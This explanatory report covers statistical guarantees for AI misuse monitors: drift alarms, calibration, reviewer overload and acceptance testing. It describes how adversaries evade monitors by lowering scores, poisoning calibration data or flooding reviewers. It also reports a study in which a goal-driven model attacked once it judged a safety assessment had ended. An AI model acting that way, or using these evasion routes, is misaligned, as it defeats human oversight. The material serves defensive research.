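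An ordinary conformal martingale eventually raises an alarm even at harmless changes. WATCH is designed to avoid this by weighting the p-values. It runs one martingale on the inputs alone, and when that martingale detects a change, WATCH starts reweighting the calibration data. A second martingale, on the weighted p-values, raises the alarm only if the weights fail to correct for the change. Prinster and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous response to infection. If more young adults arrive, the weights can adapt because the training data contain many of them. But if the patients are much older than any in the training data, the weights fail and the alarm goes off.

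The pair of martingales also helps identify the cause of a change in the data. If a new microbe makes sepsis more severe in children, the patients look the same as before but their outcomes change, so only the second martingale raises an alarm. This diagnosis requires knowing the true outcomes, so a safety team would need labels for ordinary traffic as well as for alarms.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) connects a shift alarm to a repair procedure for Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier. After an alarm, the developer records the new mix of traffic, labels some cases that no component has used before, and assigns each to either training or calibration. A candidate update must then pass a test on further held-out cases, and the developer recalibrates the shift alarm after a successful repair. In the paper's tests, ten attack campaigns each made up a growing share of traffic.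 The alarm detected all ten, but the median campaign had reached 11.5% of traffic when it was detected. An alarm with that sensitivity wouldn't detect harmful requests at a rate of one in a million.

### Changes that leave the p-values unchanged

A conformal martingale can miss even an enormous change. Exchangeable data produce evenly spread p-values, but some non-exchangeable data do too. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) gives an example with two normally distributed quantities, *X* and *Y*, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The score measures how typical *Y* is, given *X*.

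At first *X* and *Y* both have mean 0, and the expected value of *Y* for a given *X* is *X*/2. Then the mean of *X* jumps to 20 and the mean of *Y* to 10. The new data form a separate cloud of points, but *Y* still has the same expected value for a given *X*. The scores therefore have the same distribution as before, the p-values stay evenly spread, and the martingale shrinks. A much smaller jump, to a mean of 2 for both, changes the relationship between *X* and *Y*. In a simulation of this case with 10,000 points after the change, the martingale grew beyond 10²⁵⁵.

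In the undetected case, the predictions also stay as accurate as before. Likewise, a monitor's false-positive rate can't change if the distribution of benign scores doesn't. The danger is that the monitor will miss harmful requests. If attackers find a new way to phrase requests that gives them ordinary scores, the p-values stay evenly spread and a shift alarm based on the same score doesn't go off.

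A second score can help if it measures something different. In the example, adding a measure of distance from the centre of the original data reveals the jump. A developer can also run separate martingales on several scores, but must then divide the permitted false-alarm rate among them, so each one takes longer to detect a change. Any fixed set of scores may still miss some changes. Hallberg Szabadváry leaves open how often this happens with scores used in practice, and whether someone who knows the score could deliberately design a change that it misses.

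## When people or models adapt to the monitor

Some changes in the data are reactions to the monitor. A user may reword a blocked request until it goes through. A model trained with a penalty for setting off alarms may learn to misbehave without setting them off. Either way, new harmful examples tend to score lower than the ones the developer tested.

### What an adversary can change

The proof behind the conformal threshold compares a new benign case only with benign calibration cases, so an adversary who changes only harmful cases can't raise the false-positive rate. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proves this even for an adversary who knows the calibration set, the code and every past decision. The result requires that the developer collected the calibration set before deployment and that benign cases stay exchangeable with it. When Balachandran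 tested harmful cases that imitated unusual benign ones, the false-positive rate stayed the same but the detection rate fell.

An adversary who adapts to the monitor can reduce detection almost to zero. In the earlier example, benign scores average 0 and harmful scores average 3, both with a standard deviation of 1, and a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate detects 75% of harmful cases. If the adversary lowers the harmful average to 0, the monitor detects 1% of harmful cases, no better than random alarms. If the average falls to −1, it detects 0.04%.

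| What the adversary can change | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful inputs | Stays within the bound | Can fall to the false-positive rate or below |
| Benign inputs | Can exceed the bound | Unchanged, but extra alarms may overwhelm reviewers |
| Choice of calibration cases | Rises if high-scoring benign cases are missing, falls if there are too many | Rises or falls with the false-positive rate |
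| Labels of calibration cases | Falls if high-scoring harmful cases have a benign label, rises if high-scoring benign cases have a harmful one | Rises or falls with the false-positive rate |

### Bounding missed detections

A miss-rate bound calibrated on past harmful cases fails if attackers make new ones score lower. In the example, a threshold of 1.72 misses 10% of harmful cases when their average score is 3. It misses 39% if attackers lower the average to 2, and 76% if they lower it to 1. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) shows formally that, for monitors of computer networks, a guarantee calibrated on unaltered data can fail by any amount once an adversary shifts the scores.

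A miss rate also applies only to a single attempt. With a 10% miss rate, someone who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of getting at least one past the monitor, unless an earlier alarm leads to a ban.

Recalibrating on recent traffic doesn't solve the problem unless somebody labels it. Suppose more cases than usual start to exceed the threshold. Benign traffic may have changed, or harmful cases may have arrived with the same scores as the most unusual benign ones. Balachandran proves that the unlabelled traffic can look identical either way. If α is the target false-positive rate and π is the share of traffic that would be harmful under the second explanation, the share above the old threshold is π + α(1 − π) in both cases. To be safe if the traffic is benign, the developer must raise the threshold until only a share α exceeds it. If the new cases are in fact harmful, the monitor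 then detects at most

α / [π + α(1 − π)]

of them. With a 0.1% target and 1% harmful traffic, that is 9%, although the old threshold would have detected them all. Only labels can show which explanation is right, so someone has to read a sample of the high-scoring cases.

### The case for each approach

Error control is attractive because it doesn't require predicting what attackers will do. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) sets each monitor's threshold from benign records alone, which fixes the false-positive rate regardless of how common misuse is. A team that can handle 280 false alarms a week can plan for them without knowing next month's attacks. But Bista and colleagues explicitly exclude the detection rate from their guarantee, so a monitor would still satisfy it even if new attacks had made the monitor useless.

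The case for trained classifiers is that developers can improve them in response to attacks. They can pay people to try to defeat a classifier, add the successful attacks to its training data and test it again. Paid attackers made about 198,000 attempts against Constitutional Classifiers++ and found only one high-risk vulnerability. This is direct evidence of how well a classifier detects attacks, which calibration on benign cases cannot provide. Lower error on ordinary test data is weaker evidence, since the improvements in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

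Retraining a detector can make it raise more false alarms. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a detector on pages with malicious pop-ups cut the success rate of attacks on two agents from 91.5% and 87.0% to zero. On harmless versions of the pop-ups, the detector's false-positive rate rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for one agent and 76.7% for the other. The detector had probably learned to recognise pop-ups in general.

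Those results don't show how much better the retrained detector separates attacks from harmless pop-ups, because the false-positive rate changed too. A developer could find out by raising the threshold until the false-positive rate on harmless pop-ups returned to 1.1%, then measuring how many attacks got through. The two approaches work well together here because retraining adapts the score to new attacks, and recalibration on harmless lookalikes keeps the new false alarms within the budget.

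### Contaminated calibration data

Harmful cases mislabelled as benign raise the threshold, and when the false-positive target is low, even a few can have a large effect. With 9,999 calibration cases and a 0.1% target, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. The table shows what happens if some of the 9,999 are harmful cases that score above all the benign ones. New harmful cases again score 3 on average.

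| Mislabelled harmful cases at the top | Average false-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 46% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 38% |
| 9 | 0.01% | 21% |
| 10, each with a score of 6 | Almost 0% | 0.1% |

With five mislabelled cases, the threshold rises from the tenth-highest benign score to the fifth-highest. With ten, the threshold is itself one of the mislabelled scores, and the monitor flags almost nothing. The false-positive bound holds in every row, so checking only false alarms would not reveal the problem.

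Low-scoring contamination has the opposite effect, but a much weaker one. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, derive a bound that covers both kinds. If *n*₀ calibration cases are benign and *n*₁ mislabelled cases all score below the threshold, the false-positive rate is at most

α[1 + *n*₁/(*n*₀ + 1)].

To double the limit, an adversary would therefore have to add about as many low-scoring cases as there are benign ones. Removing high-scoring benign cases is far more effective. Deleting the ten highest-scoring cases from a clean set of 9,999 raises the average false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.19%.

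Developers can make this mistake themselves when they try to clean the calibration data. Bashari and colleagues tested several remedies on six image-recognition tasks in which 5% of the calibration images were outliers. With a 1% target, calibrating on the contaminated set gave a false-positive rate of 0.4%, and a detector calibrated on a clean set would have caught almost twice as many outliers. Deleting the top-scoring 5% without checking them raised the false-positive rate to 3.6%, because many of the deleted images were normal.

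The best remedy was to label the 50 highest-scoring images and delete only the outliers among them. This raised detection to 1.8 times that of the contaminated set, with a false-positive rate of 0.8%. Labelling 50 images at random and calibrating on the normal ones gave a monitor that never raised an alarm, because 50 cases are too few for a 1% target. The method's proof holds for at most α(*n* + 1) labels, which is ten in the example with 9,999 cases. Labelling ten cases would find every mislabelled case in the table and loosen the false-positive bound only from 0.1% to 0.11%.

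Contamination can also build up without an attacker if a detector learns from its own decisions. Balachandran studied detectors that store the most suspicious unlabelled cases as examples of outliers and score new cases partly by their similarity to them. Each normal case stored by mistake makes similar normal cases look more suspicious, so the detector stores more of them. When outliers were rare and came in bursts, over 90% of the stored examples were normal, and the area under the ROC curve fell by 0.163 on average. Admitting only cases that were extreme relative to a fixed benign set kept the share of normal examples to about 11% or less, but detection was still no better than with a detector that stored nothing.

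### Exhausting the reviewers

A false-positive bound covers ordinary benign traffic, but not harmless messages that someone writes to set off alarms. If half of these messages succeed, 600 of them produce 300 false alarms, more than the 280 a week that two reviewers could handle in the earlier example. A harmful case that the monitor detects may then wait in a queue or get only a quick look.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who catches every harmful action in the first 25 reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points per review, to a minimum of 20%. If an attacker first sends 50 harmless actions, a monitor that flags 88% of routine actions raises 44 alarms, and the reviewer then misses a harmful action about 40% of the time. With a monitor that flags 26%, the reviewer misses nothing until the attacker has sent about 100 harmless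 actions. A lower false-positive rate therefore forces the attacker to send more harmless actions first but doesn't prevent the attack.

Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue and did not measure it in people. Turan also assumed that a fresh reviewer is perfect, which is optimistic, since the testers in Anthropic's study blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

Too many alarms can do damage even when nobody causes them on purpose. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) cites the 2013 breach of the retailer Target. A monitoring system correctly flagged the intrusion, but the security team, possibly overloaded with false positives, dismissed the warnings, and the attackers had three weeks to take 40 million credit card records.

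Grouping alarms by account and limiting how many from each account reach a reviewer would make flooding harder, although an attacker with many accounts could still do it. Cases over the limit must not be released automatically, or an attacker could use the limit to get a harmful request through.

### Guarantees for bounded changes to an input

Robust conformal methods extend the guarantee to inputs that an adversary has altered by no more than a fixed amount. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, state the promise for prediction sets, which are lists of possible labels for an input. The set must contain the true label with probability at least 1 − α for every altered input *x̃* that satisfies

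‖*x̃* − *x*‖ ≤ ε,

where *x* is the original input and ε is the largest permitted change. The methods calculate how far such a change could move the score and allow for the worst case.

A monitor could use the same idea to bound missed detections. Suppose its score can change by at most *L* times the change in the input. An adversary can then lower a harmful input's score by at most *L*ε, so lowering the threshold by *L*ε preserves the original bound on the miss rate. If *L*ε is 0.5, the threshold of 1.72 in the earlier example becomes 1.22. The miss rate stays at or below 10% under any permitted change, but the false-positive rate rises from 4.3% to 11%.

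It is difficult to find a value of *L* that is both correct and small. Earlier methods averaged the score over many noisy copies of the input or used formal verification. Massena and colleagues criticise these methods as too slow for large models or too cautious to be useful. They use networks designed to have a known limit on *L*, which adds almost no computation, and test them on standard image collections. In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Qian and Xing (2025) instead calibrate on attacked inputs. With a suitable calibration attack, the coverage of their prediction sets stays within a chosen tolerance over a range of attack strengths.

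These guarantees suit images because a small change in pixel values usually leaves the content the same. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) describes a common version that limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered pixel values. Text has no comparable measure, because a request can keep its meaning when every word is replaced and reverse it when "not" is added. A limit of five changed characters would cover typos but not paraphrase or translation, and a limit loose enough to cover those would also include a huge number of harmless texts. For a monitor that reads conversations, the guarantee therefore usually covers changes that matter little.

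### A monitor based on a physical limit

Detection is easier to guarantee when the harm requires a measurable quantity to change. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes a monitor for a language-model agent that schedules engine maintenance. A separate model uses sensor readings to predict how many more cycles an engine will last. An attacker who alters the readings can make a healthy engine seem close to failure or a failing one seem healthy.

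The monitor relies on the fact that an engine's remaining life never rises and falls by at most one cycle per cycle of use. It carries forward the last 30 predictions it accepted for the engine and raises an alarm if the new prediction is too far from what they imply. An undetected manipulation can therefore shift the prediction by at most

*m* + τ,

where *m* is the gap between the unaltered prediction and the limit implied by the engine's history, and τ is the calibrated tolerance. If the history allows at most 80 remaining cycles, the unaltered prediction is 78 and the tolerance is 15, an attacker can add at most 17 cycles without setting off an alarm.

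Arunkumar and colleagues set the tolerance by applying conformal risk control to whole engine histories, because successive readings overlap and are not exchangeable. They use the procedure to keep the expected share of an engine's unaltered readings that set off an alarm at or below 5%.

They compared the monitor with other defences on simulated engine data. Attackers tried to trigger needless maintenance on healthy engines, and the adaptive attacker knew each defence's threshold.

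| Defence | Alarms on unaltered readings | Success of a fixed attack | Success of an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal threshold on the prediction's uncertainty | 5.0% | 23.5% | 92.5% |
| Detector of unusual sensor readings | 1.9% | 0.0% | 50.4% |
| Prediction model trained on attacks | None | 3.7% | 48.5% |
| Physical-limit monitor | 2.7% | 0.6% | 4.6% |

The detector of unusual readings stopped the fixed attack completely but failed about half the time against an attacker who adapted to it. The conformal threshold on uncertainty kept alarms on unaltered readings at its 5% target but did worst under attack, so calibration alone can't explain why the physical-limit monitor succeeded. That monitor's score is harder to manipulate because it depends on how engines wear out.

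The bound covers one reading at a time, and a persistent attacker can gradually distort the history the monitor uses to judge new readings. This attacker succeeded on 63.8% of healthy readings. Resetting the history at an inspection every 25 cycles reduced this to 48.0%. An attacker who only wanted to overwhelm the reviewers could force alarms on 96.1% of the agent's decisions, because the 5% limit covers only unaltered readings.

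A monitor for software agents could use the method for quantities such as money spent or files deleted. But no similar law limits how the meaning of a conversation can change from one message to the next.

### Secrecy, random checks and dissimilar scores

A false-positive guarantee doesn't depend on secrecy, but detection may. In the engine tests of the detector of unusual readings, the adaptive attacker's knowledge of the threshold accounted for much of the difference between 0.0% and 50.4% success. It is harder to predict how long a secret will last. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, gave a language model a harmful goal and only noisy clues about whether a safety assessment was still under way. While the assessment was running, the model put the probability that it had ended at 0.07 on average. Afterwards, that average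 was 0.74, and the model concentrated its attacks in this later period.

Random checks during an assessment don't help if approval is permanent and the adversary behaves normally until approval. Singh proves that making the test stricter or secretly randomising it doesn't remove this problem. Suppose an unattacked system passes the assessment 95% of the time, and an approved system runs 1,000 tasks without checks. If an attacker can raise the rate of harmful outcomes on those tasks from 1% to 50%, the expected number of extra harmful outcomes is 1,000 × 0.49 × 0.95, or about 465.

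Checks that continue after approval are more useful. If reviewers check a random 1% of tasks and recognise any harm they find, an attacker who causes harm in 300 tasks has a 5% chance of escaping detection. A single harmful task has a 99% chance of escaping the checks, so they protect poorly against one irreversible act. Singh also tested continuous monitoring that could withdraw approval. Against an adversary who could see the monitor's rule and current evidence, the monitor reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 planned tasks, partly because the system ran fewer tasks.

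Using several scores can help if they rely on different evidence. Arunkumar and colleagues added a second check that compares the agent's maintenance decision with the one a fixed rule would make from the same prediction. With the sensor monitor alone, malicious text changed the agent's decision in 26% of tests, and attacks on the sensors succeeded in 8%. With the decision check alone, the rates were 0% and 88%. With both, they were 0% and 12%. The 0% rates follow from the design, because the decision check rejects any decision that differs from the rule's.

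Adding a score can also reduce detection, because the scores share the false-positive budget. Balachandran gave half of the budget to each of two scores calculated from the same features. At the median, the second score detected nothing extra, and the pair's detection rate was 11 percentage points lower than the first score's with the whole budget.

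## Testing whether a monitor is fit for use

To know whether a monitor is fit for use, a developer has to test the finished version, including its threshold, on cases like those it will process in deployment. Otherwise, the developer could miss that the monitor detects almost nothing despite keeping its false-positive rate within the budget, or that it has no usable threshold despite ranking harmful cases well.

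### An acceptance test

1. Fix the alarm unit, the moment of scoring, the alarm budget and the lowest acceptable detection rate.
2. Split the data into three parts by task, so that near-copies of a task stay in the same part.
3. Train the score on the first part, set the threshold on the second, and freeze both.
4. Run the frozen monitor once on the third part.
5. Report the false-positive rate and the detection rate, each with a confidence interval.

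The information available to a monitor depends on when it scores. A monitor meant to block commands must be tested using only the information that exists before each command runs.

Near-copies of training tasks in the test set can inflate the results, because a monitor may recognise them. Xueping Gao's *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* found that 207 of the 969 requests in one published test set also appeared in the accompanying training set. Removing them barely changed the detection rate, but nobody could have known that beforehand. In another data set, Gao replaced a marker that identified individual cases, because a probe could have learned the marker instead of the harm.

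Testing once matters because the best of many results is partly luck. Suppose a developer tries twenty monitors, each with a true detection rate of 60%, on the same 38 harmful cases. If their errors are independent, the best monitor will appear to detect about 75%. Dropping failed runs can also bias the result, because the tasks that crash may be the difficult ones. In one of Gao's tests, 25 of 1,190 runs did not finish, and Gao reported them without running replacements.

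The monitor passes if the upper end of the false-positive interval is within the budget and the lower end of the detection interval is above the minimum. If either interval includes its limit, the test was too small to decide. The report should also state the prompt and the decision rule. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), which tested language models as code reviewers, found that error rates on scientific code changed with the deliverable named in the task.

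### Gao's four tests

Gao applied this procedure to probes on language models' activations in four tests. In the first, the probe had to recognise inputs that describe high-stakes situations. In the second, it had to predict whether Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, would refuse a request. The third used AgentDojo, a collection of tasks in which an attacker hides instructions in the data an agent reads, and the probe had to predict whether the agent would follow them. In the fourth, which used ST-WebAgentBench, the probe had to predict whether a browser agent would fail its task.

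Each test compared a monitor that used only the visible text, a monitor that used only activations, and a joint monitor that used both. Gao set thresholds with the 95% high-probability rule for false-positive limits of 5% and 10%, and required a detection rate of at least 80% at each limit. The table gives the joint monitor's results. AUROC is the area under the ROC curve.

| Test | Benign calibration cases | AUROC | False positives and detection, 5% limit | False positives and detection, 10% limit |
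|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64% | 2.3%, 74% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4%, 72% | 9.1%, 78% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.799 | 0%, 3% | 20.0%, 58% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

No monitor met the 80% requirement. Gao traces the failures to three separate questions.

*Are there enough benign cases to certify a threshold?* On ST-WebAgentBench, 23 benign cases were too few even for a 10% limit, so the monitor had to abstain despite an AUROC of 0.87. The high-stakes test had 69, enough to set a threshold for a 5% limit, but one stricter than necessary. With that many cases, the rule uses the highest benign score, which gives an average false-positive rate of only 1.4%. The threshold for the 10% limit detected 74% with an actual false-positive rate of 2.3%, so a threshold that used the full 5% would have detected at least as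 much on the same test data. Part of the shortfall from 80% detection comes from having too little calibration data.

*Does the score separate harmful from benign cases at that threshold?* The refusal test had 372 calibration cases, so a shortage of data explains less of its result. Under the 5% limit, the activation monitor detected 75% of harmful cases with an ordinary tuned threshold and 72% with the certified one. More calibration data could raise detection by only a few points, and catching the remaining cases would require a better score.

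AgentDojo gave the most extreme result. A probe that averaged the activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.922 on single attempts. Of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker, it detected none at the 5% limit and four at the 10% limit. Part of this gap arises because Gao calculated the detection rates on groups of ten attempts rather than single attempts.

*Does the threshold hold on new data?* On AgentDojo, the three main monitors had false-positive rates between 18.7% and 20.0%, although their thresholds were meant to keep the rates below 10%. The threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores, which should give an average rate of 5%, or about four false alarms in 75 cases. The activation monitor raised 14, and Gao calculated that 14 or more would occur only 0.17% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution.

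That calculation treats the cases as independent. If several cases shared a user's task, as the design suggests, large deviations would be more common, and the evidence for a shift would be weaker than 0.17% implies. The rates still show that the certificate did not protect this deployment. At the 5% limit, the text monitor's only two false alarms were both in tasks that used the messaging program Slack, where its false-positive rate was 14%, compared with 2.7% overall.

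Comparing the joint monitor with the text monitor shows what access to activations added. At the 5% limit, the joint monitor detected 26 percentage points more than the text monitor on high-stakes inputs and 11 points more on refusals. On AgentDojo, the joint monitor detected one case and the text monitor detected two.

### How far Gao's results reach

The AgentDojo rates differ from ordinary false-positive and detection rates because they count cases rather than individual attempts. Gao ran each case ten times. A case counted as a false alarm if the monitor raised an alarm on any attempt in which the agent behaved safely, and as a detection if it raised one on any attempt in which the agent obeyed the attacker. Of the 82 cases, 31 had attempts of both kinds and counted towards both rates. Counting by case suits a system that may retry a task up to ten times, but not one that runs each task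 once or stops at the first alarm.

When Gao recalculated the results using only the first attempt, the false-positive rates at the 10% limit were 8.8% for the text monitor and 11.8% for the joint monitor, much closer to the target. But this left only 34 safe cases and 14 unsafe ones. Depending on which of the ten attempts Gao used, the joint monitor's detection rate at the 10% limit ranged from 0% to 96%.

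Even the full AgentDojo test had only 38 unsafe cases, below the minimum of 40 that Gao had set. The agents in the last two tests ran on Qwen 2.5 7B, which is far less capable than the models that companies now deploy. Gao worked alone, and had seen earlier results on the first two data sets before analysing them. The four tests are not a random sample of uses, so they can't show how often activation monitors fail in general. But they do show that a monitor can have a good AUROC and still have any of the three failures.

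### Why AUROC misleads at low false-positive rates

The AUROC is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random benign one, with ties counting as half. It also equals the detection rate averaged over all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%. Detection rates at false-positive rates below 1% can therefore change the AUROC by at most 0.01.

Suppose that with one monitor, 5% of benign cases score above every harmful case and the rest score below every harmful case. Its AUROC is 0.95, but it detects no harmful cases at a 1% false-positive rate. With a second monitor, 70% of harmful cases score above every benign case, and the other 30% have the same distribution of scores as benign cases. Its AUROC is 0.85, but it detects about 70% of harmful cases at a 1% false-positive rate. A developer who can tolerate few false alarms should choose the second monitor.

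Letting a model reason before it answers can cause this kind of failure. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to recognise unsafe text. Written reasoning raised overall accuracy but cut the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate from 40.0% to 13.8%. It pushed scores towards 0 and 1 even when the answer was wrong. In one example from a related model, the estimated probability that a harmless text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. No threshold can separate such a text from harmful ones. Combining the scores produced with and without reasoning kept most of the benefits of each.

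*PSA*, a forum post on how to report results for classifiers that detect misaligned AI, recommends giving the detection rate at false-positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and plotting the ROC curve on logarithmic scales so that the low rates are visible. *Partial VOROS* (2025) calculates an area using only the part of the ROC plot that satisfies limits on precision and on the number of alarms. On hospital data, this measure ranked classifiers for patient alerts better than the alternatives did.

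A developer might also train the score specifically for low false-positive rates, but Gao's attempts had mixed results. Gao retrained the refusal monitor to do well only at false-positive rates up to 10%. The AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% limit rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false positives fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This test was exploratory because Gao had already seen the test results. A version for rates up to 5%, which Gao froze separately, reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%, possibly because such training depends on the few benign examples with the highest scores, which makes overfitting easy.

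A detection rate measured at the right threshold can still mislead if the test includes harmful requests that the protected model would refuse anyway, because catching those prevents little harm. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set the thresholds of seven monitors so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 benign prompts. Every monitor detected a smaller share of the harmful requests that the model would answer than of those it would refuse. A developer should therefore report detection separately for the requests that the model would answer.

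### Checking a claimed false-positive rate

Suppose a developer reports no false alarms in *n* independent benign cases. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug regulators use this rule of three to put an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that nobody had in a trial.

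At the 5% limit on AgentDojo, Gao's activation monitor raised no false alarms in 75 cases, so the 95% upper bound on its false-positive rate is about 3/75, or 4%. Gao reports 4.8%, the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side. Neither bound is low enough to support a claim of a 1% false-positive rate.

A test that allows some false alarms needs more cases.

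| False alarms in the test | 95% upper bound | Benign cases needed to support a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | About 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | About 4,700 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | About 10,500 |
| 10 | 17.0/*n* | About 17,000 |

The smallest test is rarely the best choice, because a good monitor will often fail it. If a monitor's true false-positive rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of raising no false alarms on 3,000 benign cases. With 17,000 cases and up to ten false alarms allowed, its chance of passing is 76%. The developer must choose the test size beforehand, because adding cases until the bound looks good is another form of sampling to a foregone conclusion.

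As in calibration, *n* is the number of independent cases. If 3,000 steps come from 30 tasks, the bound may be closer to 3/30, or 10%, than to 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

This test works for both tuned and certified thresholds, and a tuned threshold that passes it also has a bound. A certified threshold has its bound before the test, so the test mainly checks the assumption behind that bound. On AgentDojo, the test revealed the problem.

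### Why detection is harder to measure

The precision of a detection rate depends on the number of harmful cases in the test. On AgentDojo, the joint monitor detected 22 of 38 harmful cases at the 10% limit, and the 95% interval runs from 41% to 74%. To measure a detection rate of 80% to within five percentage points, a developer needs about 250 harmful cases. If 100 in a million tasks are harmful, a random sample would need 2.5 million tasks to contain that many. With that sample, the developer could measure a false-positive rate of 0.05% to within about 0.003 percentage points.

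Someone also has to label those tasks, and small labelling errors overwhelm rare harm. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to prohibited content. If θ is the true share, *r* the share of violations that the labeller recognises, and *f* the share of harmless items it mislabels, the measured share is

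*r*θ + *f*(1 − θ).

When 0.1% of views are violations and the labeller mislabels 0.1% of harmless ones, about half of the apparent violations are mistakes.

Labelling errors can severely distort a measured detection rate. Among a million tasks with 100 harmful ones, a labeller with the same 0.1% error rate would wrongly label about 1,000 benign tasks as harmful. If the monitor detects 80 of the 100 harmful tasks and flags 1% of the mislabelled ones, its measured detection rate is 90 of 1,100, or 8%, while its true rate is 80%. If the labeller and the monitor tend to make the same mistakes, the measured rate can instead be too high. People therefore have to check the cases that a model labels as harmful before using them to calculate a detection rate.

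Pinterest reduces the labelling work by sampling items in proportion to

views × (risk score + a small constant),

and then weighting each label by the inverse of the item's chance of selection. The constant gives low-scoring items some chance of selection. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines this kind of sampling with a division of the cases into groups, which protects against a poorly calibrated score. For a safety monitor, the sampling score should differ from the monitor's own. Harm that the monitor scores low would otherwise rarely enter the sample, and the few such cases that did would carry enormous weights.

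Reviewing alarms alone can't replace this sampling, since a monitor with 80 confirmed alarms could have caught 80 of 100 harmful tasks or 80 of 800. *Post-Audit Mirage* (2026) shows formally that an audit can't recover outcomes that nobody observed.

Synthetic tests provide larger samples, but they don't directly measure how often a monitor misses real dangerous actions. According to gu-log (2026), a blog that summarises Anthropic's tests of auto mode, the monitor missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The sampling error is less than two percentage points either way. The 17% miss rate on 52 real dangerous actions is far less precise, but it is based on the behaviour that the monitor has to catch.

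### Matching the monitor to the situation

A developer with few examples of harm can still train a classifier if harmless examples are plentiful. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on one to ten examples of spam. Using 1,750 harmless emails, rather than just matching the number of spam examples, raised detection at a 1% false-positive rate by an average of 9 percentage points for the best probes. The gain was 3 points on a test of dishonest answers. Spam is an easy concept for language models, so a new kind of misbehaviour may need more examples. Labels for alarms may also be scarce. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) ranks unlabelled alarms using a small set of cases that people have verified as safe. When only 5% of the alarms could be reviewed, its method found a third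 more false alarms than the best earlier method. This saves review time but doesn't reveal harm that the monitor missed.

When the monitored model changes often, resetting the threshold may not be enough, because the monitor's ranking of inputs can also deteriorate. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) froze probes and updated the models they monitored. For probes that detect high-stakes inputs, the median AUROC loss was only 0.014, but the median drop in detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate was 12 percentage points. Storing the model's weights at lower precision did little damage, while fine-tuning often did a lot. Moving a probe to a different model is riskier. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), detection of harmful conversations at a 10% false-positive rate fell from 82% to 55% after such a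 move, and calibration raised it only to 64%.

If a monitor will face adversaries, testers need to look for its weak points instead of sampling cases at random. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses an e-process that lets testers choose each new case based on earlier results and stop at any time. Suppose a developer claims that a monitor detects at least 80% of every common kind of attack, and testers suspect that it detects only 50% of some kind. Each miss multiplies the evidence against the claim by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, and each detection multiplies it by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. If the first four attacks are all missed, the evidence rises from 1 to about 39, enough to reject the claim at the 5% level. If the testers find no weakness, more skilled testers still might.

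The table gives a reasonable starting point for five common situations.

| Situation | Score | Threshold rule | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant benign traffic | Classifier or probe trained on benign and harmful examples | High-probability rule on recent benign cases, or a tuned threshold that passes a large separate test | The false-positive rate on similar traffic is below a stated limit with 95% confidence |
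| Few labels | Prompted model, or a probe trained on a few harmful and many benign examples | Certified threshold if there are enough verified benign cases; otherwise, review of the highest scores | A false-positive bound if the threshold is certified, and only a rough detection rate |
| Long tasks | Score for each step, or accumulated evidence if the step scores are weak | Certified threshold on the highest value in each benign task | At most a stated share of benign tasks raise any alarm, for a similar mix of task lengths |
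| Fast-changing models | Separate text classifier, or a probe that the developer retests after every update | New threshold from benign cases run through the updated system | Both error rates apply only to the version tested |
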